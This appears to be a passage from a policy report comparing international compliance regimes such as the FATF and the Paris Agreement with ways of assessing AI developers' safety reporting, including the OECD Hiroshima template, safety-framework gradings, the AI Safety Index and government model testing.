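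Reviews have fallen behind reporting. Experts had finished 84 reviews by July 2026, and the committee was still discussing how to recognise a "significant and persistent" inconsistency in a country's reports. It can take up such an inconsistency only if the country consents. The next reports are due at the end of December 2026, before many countries have answered questions about their first reports.

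The larger weakness is that the climate targets are too low to limit warming to 1.5°C. Fully meeting the new targets would cut global emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met the targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. Scientists say the 1.5°C limit requires a cut of about 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The United States has also left the Paris Agreement for a second time, which lowered the estimated cut.

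Downs and colleagues would predict this shallow compliance, and it is consistent with the results of the pledge-and-review experiment. AI developers that write their own risk thresholds have as much freedom as countries that set their own targets, so they could all publish frameworks and still choose very lenient thresholds.

### Money laundering and the banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can put pressure on countries by publicly listing those that fall short, which neither treaty does. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its remit later grew to include terrorist financing. About 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries visit a country, rate its laws and how well they work, and publish their findings. A country with poor ratings gets time to improve. If it makes too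 little progress, the FATF puts it on the public list and agrees on an action plan with it. The country leaves the list after a visit confirms that it has carried out the plan.

The FATF can't fine anyone, and it doesn't ask governments to take countermeasures against countries on the milder of its two lists. But regulators can fine a bank heavily for handling laundered money, so the bank has its own reason to be careful with a listed country. It may ask for more documents, delay payments or close the accounts of the country's banks. Local companies then struggle to pay foreign suppliers, and they complain to their government.

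In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than unlisted ones. She attributes this largely to pressure from banks and investors, which she argues works if markets trust the assessor and the country competes for foreign money. North Korea, which has been on the stricter list for years, has little access to foreign banks left to lose.

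The FATF lists countries because of their weaknesses, so Morse's comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. A listed country also gets an action plan and close attention from its peers, and either could speed up a new law without any pressure from banks. Pressure from banks is still a plausible cause, because they have a financial reason to read the list.

Critics object that a country can pass a law to get off the list and then not apply it. The FATF's own findings partly support this. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them work.

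In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies establish who their customers are, as international standards require. They posed as customers and emailed thousands of these firms, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens were more careful than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Tax havens had faced years of threats and blacklists, while the United States had not, so outside pressure may have changed what firms in the havens did as well as what the law there required.

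The same method would suit AI. Without warning the developer, a tester could pose as an ordinary user and ask its public model for help that its safety policy forbids. This would show how the policy works in practice, but not how the developer treats models it hasn't released.

### The Ease of Doing Business ranking

The World Bank had no power over its members' business regulations, but from the mid-2000s it ranked countries by how easy those regulations made it to run a company. The ranking eventually covered 190 economies. Bank staff scored the steps, time and cost of tasks such as registering a company or getting a building permit, relying heavily on answers from local lawyers and accountants.

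*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examines the influence of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Records of reforms showed that states responded to being ranked, and some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do better. An experiment with US portfolio managers tested whether the rankings affected how investors saw a country. India's government spent years trying to rise, and it also began ranking the country's own states. Politicians there believed that a better rank would please investors and voters, and officials cared about how it reflected on them.

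India rose from 142nd to 63rd in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking in five years. Part of the rise came from changes in the Bank's method, and the Bank measured India only in Delhi and Mumbai. A government could therefore improve its rank without changing much for companies elsewhere in the country. A ranking of AI developers that tested only their best-known model would similarly encourage them to focus their safety work on that model.

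Because the ranking was influential, the people who compiled it also came under pressure. The Bank paused publication in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. An outside law firm reported that Bank staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior leaders, at a time when the Bank was seeking more capital from its members. The changes put China in 78th place instead of 85th. The most prominent official in the report rejected its findings about her. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

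The Bank also sold advice to some of the governments it ranked, so it had a conflict of interest similar to the Gujarat auditors'. An organisation that grades AI developers could protect itself by publishing enough of its data for others to recalculate the grades. The pressure on it would grow as customers and investors paid more attention to the grades.

### How the four systems differ

| | Nuclear convention | Paris Agreement | FATF | Ease of Doing Business |
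|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the results | Mainly other countries' regulators | Governments, campaigners and journalists | Banks, investors and governments | Investors, politicians and journalists |
| Who can punish a laggard | Nobody under the convention | Nobody, though the committee can name it | Banks, and governments in the worst cases | Investors, by going elsewhere |
| Who checks | Peers, through questions | Expert reviewers | Visiting assessors from other countries | World Bank staff |
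| What help is available | IAEA advice and review visits on request | Money for reports, a guide and consultations | An action plan and technical assistance | Advice from the World Bank |
| What laggards did | Most reported; some stayed silent; Iran never joined | Most reported late; targets remained weak | Many passed laws; enforcement varied | Many changed the rules that the Bank scored |

The two systems backed by banks and investors also required changes that were easier to make, so their success doesn't show that market pressure works better than diplomacy. A parliament can pass a law on terrorist financing in a few months, whereas rebuilding old reactors or closing coal plants takes years and costs billions. No one has tested whether pressure from banks could make a government do either.

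The evidence is better for less demanding requests. Peer pressure, reminders and help were enough to get a report from most members of both treaties, including many that missed the deadline. The FATF's record suggests that a public list can even get states to change their laws, if ignoring the list would be risky for its readers.

A bank can face a fine because of its customer's conduct, but a company that buys an AI model from a developer with no safety framework usually faces no penalty today. Governments could give buyers a reason to check by making a published framework a condition of public contracts, or insurers could charge more to cover a company that uses an unlisted developer's model. Neither step would have much effect on a developer that doesn't sell to businesses.

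## Company reports made to the OECD's common template

Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, an AI developer files a public account of its safety practices, much as a country does under the nuclear safety convention, but no peers send the developer questions about it. The OECD publishes the account as the developer wrote it and leaves readers to judge it.

### How a developer reports

The template follows the G7 code of conduct. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists the subjects of the code's eleven actions: identifying risks, monitoring for weaknesses after release, public reporting, sharing information, risk management, security, marking AI-generated content, safety research, using AI on global challenges, technical standards, and safeguards on the data that goes into a model.

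For the first version of the template, the OECD turned these actions into 39 questions in seven sections. The section on identifying risks draws on four of the actions, for example, and the section on benefits to society draws on one. Three questions give an idea of the wording:

- "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" This is process reporting. A developer can describe who receives the test results without revealing whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.
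- "How often are security measures reviewed?" This is also process reporting, although the answer may be a number. A company could review its security every month and still have had several break-ins.
- "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" This comes closer to outcome reporting, but a developer can answer yes without describing a single incident.

The developer submits its answers online. The OECD may then ask for supporting information that it won't publish, or for an extra report before the next yearly one. The OECD doesn't edit the answers, so the developer is responsible for any secrets it reveals by mistake.

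Companies that take part are recognized under the framework's brand. The OECD warns that this does not mean it endorses their practices or certifies that they follow the code. Customers who see the brand can therefore tell that a company answered the questions, but not whether its answers were good or true.

### Who has reported

Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the reporting framework between July and September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025 and announced the first 19 reports that April in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. It had received 25 reports by the end of 2025.

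*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, covers the first 24 reports submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7, which had asked for the framework.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of its common template on 28 May 2026. It asked organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be in its next analysis. It published 31 new reports on 2 October and four more in November. By 30 November it listed 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 from the second.

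The table shows which large developers of general-purpose models had reported by then. The OECD's list omits the name of one American company in each round. In the first round that company was Google, which the OECD named in its April 2025 announcement, and it was probably Google in the second round too.

| Developer | First round (2025) | Second round (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
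| Google | Reported | Probably reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | No report, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | No report, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

Mistral AI, Meta and xAI have never submitted a report using the OECD's template. Neither has IBM, although it belongs to a group of organisations that support the Hiroshima process.

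Some other developers are not eligible to report. A company must come from a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or from a country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues list 13 countries, including the United Arab Emirates, that support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations the OECD excludes. The Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments but, unlike Meta, is ineligible to report. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are probably ineligible too.

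Companies that stop reporting are harder to notice than companies that never started, because the OECD keeps old reports on its list and readers have to check the dates to see who has lapsed. The rules call for a new report at least every twelve months. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 first-round participants, including Amazon and SoftBank, hadn't filed one under version 2.0, and their existing reports were all more than a year old. Of the 16 that did renew, only Hitachi and Infosys had a new report on the site within twelve months. The other 14 had first reported between February and April 2025 and had no newer report there until October 2026, perhaps partly because the OECD was revising the template.

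### What the OECD found in the answers

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in which Perset and Fialho Esposito compare what 20 organisations wrote about each of the template's seven subjects. The OECD hadn't verified the answers, so the analysis describes what the organisations say they do.

The answers were most similar on general methods. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, organisations combine measurements with expert judgement when they assess risks, and many attack their own models to find weaknesses. They also protect their systems in several layers by filtering training data, testing in secure environments, releasing models in stages, and screening outputs. Many have set up special committees or given their boards oversight of AI.

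Only the organisations that build highly capable models had thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but outside some large firms, few used technical tools such as watermarks to label AI-generated content. Organisations often worked with governments and academics, and less often with civil society groups.

Some of this agreement may be only in wording, since two companies can use "red teaming" for very different amounts of work. Perset and Fialho Esposito also found more advanced practices at larger technology firms. This is plausible, but the practices may also look more advanced because larger firms employ more people who know how to write such a report.

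Companies may have adopted some of these practices more because of law than because of the template. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noticed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If a company set up a risk committee to prepare for the AI Act and then described it to the OECD, its voluntary report is evidence of the law's influence.

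### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their first reports on the same evening in April 2025. The companies make similar products and answered identical questions, so their reports should be among the easiest to compare. The table summarises their answers to five questions, taken from each company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
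|---|---|---|
| How do you classify risks? | Models that score "High" on a dangerous capability need safeguards before release; "Critical" ones need them before further development | See a section of our Transparency Hub |
| How do you test models before release? | Staff, outside experts and automated tools attack the model; GPT-4o had over 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages | See another section of the hub |
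| Do you use incident reports to identify risks? | Yes | Yes |
| Do you train staff in your risk policies? | Yes, with training for new staff, yearly refreshers and written guidance | Yes, with yearly security and privacy training, and teaching on the company's safety policy for everyone who joins |
| Do you share information about incidents? | Yes, when appropriate, with customers, partners, regulators and the public | See the hub; also an agreement to share information with other developers |

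These two documents don't show whether OpenAI's testing is better or worse than Anthropic's. A reader with only the documents would probably rank OpenAI higher, because its report describes its testing and Anthropic's doesn't. Anthropic's report instead links to its Transparency Hub, a public website where the company describes its practices. Anthropic can update the site at any time, so a link from April 2025 may no longer lead to what the company was telling the public then.

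OpenAI's fuller answer still doesn't show how well its testing works. It gives the number of people who tested GPT-4o, but not how many serious weaknesses they found or how many OpenAI fixed before the launch. For some results, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the documents it publishes with important models. Other companies choose their own tests and formats for such documents, so readers who turn to them lose the advantage of a common template.

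The answers on staff training are easier to compare. Anthropic says that everyone who joins learns about its safety policy, while OpenAI describes training that depends on an employee's role. These answers suggest that Anthropic's training in its safety policy reaches more people, but they don't show that an employee who attends a course can stop an unsafe release.

A reader could therefore rank the two developers on a few details but not on safety overall. The length of the reports doesn't help with an overall ranking either. Bogen and colleagues count 60 pages in Microsoft's report, 30 in OpenAI's, 14 in one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, and 10 in Anthropic's. An outside ranking that gives credit simply for taking part would give all four the same credit.

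The problems with these two reports are common. About a third of the 24 organisations in the Brookings review relied heavily on links, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Most didn't make clear which practices they already used and which they only planned. Few included figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail in their reports, even though they have the staff to give more.

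A self-report is still useful as a dated public claim. OpenAI has stated in writing that a model with a "High" score needs safeguards before release. If it later releases one without them, critics can point to the contradiction. A series of reports could also help expose a developer that weakens its policy, since the OECD keeps the old versions. The change of template makes this harder, because the sixteen organisations that have reported in both rounds, counting Google, answered different questions each time. If a detail disappears, a critic may struggle to tell whether the company dropped the practice or the OECD dropped the question.

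### What participants gained and what critics want

Several participants told the OECD that writing their reports had helped them work out who was responsible for what and had got their technical, legal and executive teams to talk to each other more. Some organisations also used the reports to reassure clients, prepare for regulation, or show governments that they supported international norms.

These benefits matter most for a developer that can't meet the standard. A small company may discover while filling in the form that nobody is in charge of handling incidents, and then appoint someone. But participants are judging an exercise they chose to do, and better communication between teams doesn't necessarily lead to safer models. Bogen and colleagues' survey asked whether reporting had encouraged organisations to change their policies, but they don't report how many said yes. That number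 would be the best available evidence on this question.

The survey's 110 respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they don't represent the whole industry. About half had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. If so many people in this group know little about it, ordinary customers probably don't notice which developers haven't submitted reports, so a developer loses little by not submitting one.

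Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer in the form itself instead of linking elsewhere, separate what they do from what they plan, and say which parts of the report an independent auditor has checked. They also recommend that the OECD add some numerical questions and set minimum expectations for vague questions. For example, it could ask who has the authority to make decisions about a high-risk model, and whether the safety team is independent of the product team.

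Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the review's authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. The authors say donations didn't influence their findings, and several of their proposals would require more of these companies.

Most of these changes would improve reports from companies that already submit them, but one proposal could also encourage other companies to report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large corporate buyers count a good report in a developer's favour when they award contracts or funding, which would give developers that want those customers a reason to report. CAIDP goes further and urges the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, although it belongs to the same group of supporting organisations as many of the companies.

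Participants also strongly oppose ranking the reports. They told the OECD that ranking could punish honesty and discourage participation. University of Tokyo researchers heard the same objection when they interviewed 11 participants about a scoring system, according to Bogen and colleagues. The objection has some force, because a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But a company with poor practices also benefits if reports are hard to compare, and comparison was one of the framework's original aims.

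The lack of comparison between reports also weakens the unravelling argument, which holds that developers will report because silence looks bad. If readers can't tell a good developer's report from a mediocre one's, the good developer gains little by reporting, and a developer that stays silent has little to lose.

### Whether version 2.0 reaches laggards

The OECD designed version 2.0 of the template mainly for small and medium-sized firms. An organisation now states whether it develops models, builds applications or uses other companies' systems, and can concentrate on the questions for that role. The form also has a field where the organisation can name the tools and metrics it uses. A company can name a metric without giving the result, so this is still process reporting.

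The new version has brought in 19 organisations that hadn't reported before, out of 35 in the second round. They include the Paris public transport operator RATP, the advertising technology company Criteo, and the legal research service Jus Mundi. The Canadian company Cohere is the only well-known developer of large language models among the 19.

Ten of the 19 organisations are French, but none from France reported in the first round. The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris while France held the G7 presidency, so the publicity and personal invitations around the launch may have mattered as much as the simpler form. Nobody has compared organisations that received the simpler form with similar ones that received only an invitation.

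At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. It named 55 that can be matched with its later list. By 30 November, about 20 of the 55 had a new report on that list. Anthropic also reported, although it wasn't among the 55. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Capgemini were among those that had pledged but had no new report. Organisations can report at any time, so some of those without one may only be late. But the gap between pledges and reports resembles the one in the pledge-and-review experiment, in which students promised more than they gave.

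Meta and xAI probably aren't staying out because the form takes too much work. Anthropic completed the longer first version in ten pages, mostly by pointing to documents it had already published, and Meta could also spare someone to do that. A large company might worry that a lawyer could later use an inaccurate answer against it, or it might see no benefit in reporting. A shorter form wouldn't solve either problem. So far, making the template easier has brought in more participants, but not most of the large developers that were missing.

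Wider membership could still affect those developers indirectly. Bogen and colleagues found that companies that build on other companies' models often lacked the information to answer questions about data or risk. A company like RATP might ask its supplier for the missing answers, and if enough customers did the same, the supplier would have a commercial reason to publish them. Like other customer pressure, this would have little effect on a developer funded by advertising.

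### Evidence on harms and incidents

The OECD asks developers little about outcomes, but they may publish information about them elsewhere. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, looked for such information in over 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 providers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Partnership on AI rates progress on four kinds of reporting, separately for the leading providers and the rest.

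The leaders made significant progress on publishing how people use their models. They made moderate progress on research into effects on society, reports of incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. The rest of the field made moderate progress on research and feedback but only limited progress on incidents. Partnership on AI rates the rest of the field's progress on usage information as limited in one table and moderate in another.

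The public knows more than ever about how people use AI models and how the models might affect jobs, but doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Child sexual abuse material is a partial exception, because companies do report it. American law requires online services to report any they find, which may explain why there is more information about it than about other kinds of misuse.

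Companies also report some security incidents voluntarily, both in public and privately to each other, which helps every developer detect attacks sooner. Partnership on AI found that companies often overlook broader harms to users and society. Similarly, members of the chemical industry's club had fewer accidents but cut pollution less than outsiders did. In both cases, companies did more about the problems that could hurt them directly.

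Partnership on AI also warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to officials or other companies instead of the public. The EU Code's documentation form, for example, is for regulators and business customers. Private reporting may encourage companies to be frank about incidents, but it doesn't help the public see which developers are lagging.

The OECD could collect some of the missing information by adding a few figures to its yearly template, such as the number of serious incidents and how long the developer took to respond. Common definitions would be essential. Partnership on AI concluded the same about environmental effects, which companies report in different ways.

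Developers also differ in what they can count. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can study how people use it without identifying them. One that lets people download its model can't see most of how people use it, so a low count would mean very little.

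## Outside scoring of what AI companies promised and did

The OECD's reports contain only each company's own account of itself. Other groups have therefore scored AI companies from outside by checking public evidence against a common list of questions. They do not need a company's cooperation, so their scores cover laggards such as xAI that have never filled in the OECD's template.

### The White House commitments of 2023

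In 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from leading AI companies on product safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models and whether it runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They looked for answers in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

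The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The scores reflect what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and several companies have since changed their policies.

Disclosure is an especially poor guide to whether companies kept their promise to protect model weights, which had the lowest average score. A detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief, so a careful company may publish little. Wang and colleagues also give two averages for this promise, 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The difference comes entirely from the data analysis company Palantir, which they list among the companies that scored 0 percent but give 100 percent in their table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing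 that earned a point.

A high score can also be misleading. The companies averaged 92 percent on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed automatically because they didn't make models that produce them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues knew about this contradiction, but they gave credit for any constructive step because the White House hadn't defined what would count as keeping the promise.

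All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September signatories 44.6 percent. Signing earlier may have given companies slightly more time, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which would be a selection effect. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent. This suggests that the kind of company mattered more than the date it signed, though the evidence comes from only one company.

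Nobody scored these companies before they signed, so there is no baseline. The automated part of the search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first signatures. A company could therefore have earned points for practices it adopted before it signed.

### Who delivered on the Seoul commitments

The main Seoul promise was to publish a safety framework, which is easier to check because a company either has one or doesn't. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. The deadline was the French summit in February 2025. Around that time, METR listed 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI. By December 2025, it had added one from Nvidia.

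| Outcome | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 3 |
| Published one by about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft) | 8 |
| Joined METR's list later | Nvidia | 1 |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Had published none by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

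Twelve of the 20 signatories have therefore delivered a framework. Three of them had one before governments asked, so the request can account for at most the other nine, out of the 17 signatories that had no framework at the time of the summit. Some of those nine may have been planning one anyway.

The deadline seems to have helped the companies that were going to publish a framework, since eight of the nine did so by about then, but it did little for the rest. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had no public framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

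All three Chinese signatories are among the six with no framework. Two other large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign, and neither published a framework. Mistral has signed the EU Code, under which developers of the riskiest models give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that the public can't read.

### What the frameworks contain

Counting frameworks does not distinguish vague ones from precise ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the content of all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, and they took their grading standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

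The assessment scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "may consider". One criterion asks whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its tolerance for risk, mostly because the frameworks used words like "severe", which outsiders can't measure.

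Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere was last with 8, and the median was 18. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul averaged 29 percent, while the nine that published theirs afterwards averaged about 16. The Seoul request may have led companies to publish new frameworks, but most of these commit them to less than the older ones do.

Stelling and colleagues call their standard an aspiration and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. This is useful for dealing with a laggard, because a company can't easily call a measure impossible when a competitor has already put it in writing.

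The same calculation helps distinguish companies that are unwilling to improve from those that are unable to. On governance, a company that copied the best practices of its peers would score 75 percent, but the median score is 20 percent. One missing measure is an executive responsible for risk, a role that only Anthropic documents in detail. A company could create that role without any scientific advance. On risk analysis, copying the best practices would yield only 39 percent, so the companies may not yet know how to do this well.

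Other graders rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, another scoring project, gave Meta only 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, because it also considered factors such as research and published test results. SaferAI disclosed another possible source of bias in its own scoring, which is that it had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

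A score also needs updating whenever a company revises its framework, and the old text isn't always available for comparison. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in these documents, gives the example of a framework that Anthropic maintains for legal compliance. The July 2026 version lists earlier changes, including revised tiers for all four categories of severe risk. But the three previous versions were missing from the site when the researchers collected their data, so readers couldn't check whether the thresholds had become stricter.

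### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their promises. In its July 2026 edition, the institute covered nine companies and used 37 indicators in six areas:

- testing for dangerous capabilities
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which the institute calls existential safety
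- governance, including protection for whistleblowers
- sharing information

The institute's staff first collected public evidence, such as research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about matters that are hard to see from outside. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

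Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area they reviewed. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them for each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

Anthropic came first in July 2026 with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. Seven of the nine companies had also appeared in the July 2025 edition:

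| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.47 | +0.07 |

The rise in the average is too small to mean much, because the institute changed both the panel and the indicators. If one of seven reviewers were replaced by someone who graded everything a full letter lower, every company's score would fall by about 0.14, twice the rise. The number of indicators also grew from 33 to 37. The two newest cover serious incidents and military use, both in the area of current harms. If they lowered a company's grade in that area by one letter, its overall score would fall by about 0.17.

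Whether grades appear to have improved also depends on which edition is the starting point. Compared with the winter 2025 edition, only Meta's grade rose in July 2026, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

A stricter or more lenient panel would tend to move every company's score in the same direction, so a change in strictness can't easily explain why xAI fell while the other six rose. But the new indicator on incidents could have affected xAI more than the others, and the panel had less information about xAI because it had answered earlier surveys but not this one. Meta's gain of 0.26 is also larger than most of the others', though a few changed judgements could produce a gain of that size.

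### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much companies disclose about the models on which others build products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, including whether it discloses its training data, the computing power it used, and what it pays the people who label data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten companies averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023, and that 14 companies averaged 58 on the same indicators six months later.

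The average score then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive.

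Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own transparency reports for the 2025 edition: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers prepared the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI are also the four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Anthropic did answer it, and leads the AI Safety Index.

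IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest of any company, but it has never published the framework it promised in Seoul. A company can be open about how it built a model without committing to a limit on the risks it will take. Buyers who use only one of these rankings could therefore misjudge a company.

### A government tests the models

A government with enough technical staff can test models directly instead of grading documents. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

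NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that DeepSeek was behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In a security test using a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

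CAISI's test results for DeepSeek's models are evidence of outcomes, and CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's help to get them because anyone can download the models. Testing is therefore a good way to assess an open-weight developer that answers no surveys. But CAISI can't test a closed developer's unreleased models without the developer's permission, and testing a finished model doesn't show whether the company has a plan for handling a dangerous one.

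CAISI has continued these assessments. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most advanced models (CAISI, 2026), and in the same year it tested the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A developer that is behind in capability isn't necessarily behind on safety, and an older, weaker model may be less dangerous. The capability gap still matters for the leaders' behaviour, since the race model suggests that a distant competitor puts less pressure on them to cut safety work than a close one.

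The US government also has an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. CAISI's listed tasks include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and working for US dominance of international standards. CAISI has also measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which may matter to users but isn't part of the Seoul promises.

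These interests give a Chinese company or the Chinese government a reason to dismiss the jailbreak result, though they don't make it wrong. A joint test by institutes from several countries, including China, would be harder to dismiss, especially if they published enough detail for others to repeat it.

### Objections and the graders' replies

The most common objection is that scores reward paperwork. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Stelling and colleagues cite this example, but they grade only the text of the framework, so their method can't lower a company's score for breaking a promise. They also acknowledge that a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything dangerous.

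They reply that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so a company that does good work but keeps the details private still deserves a low score for its framework. They also publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a company can show where a score is wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of accountability, but it doesn't justify using the score to estimate how safe a company is.

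This objection applies less to the AI Safety Index, because the panel also considers incidents, lawsuits and the results of safety tests. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises readers to treat the grades as a guide to how companies govern themselves, not as certificates that their products are safe.

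Some indicators reward participation alone. For instance, a company gets credit for signing the Seoul commitments, even if it published no framework, and for answering the institute's own survey. The institute also labels both OpenAI's and Anthropic's OECD reports a "Substantive Submission", although one is more detailed than the other.

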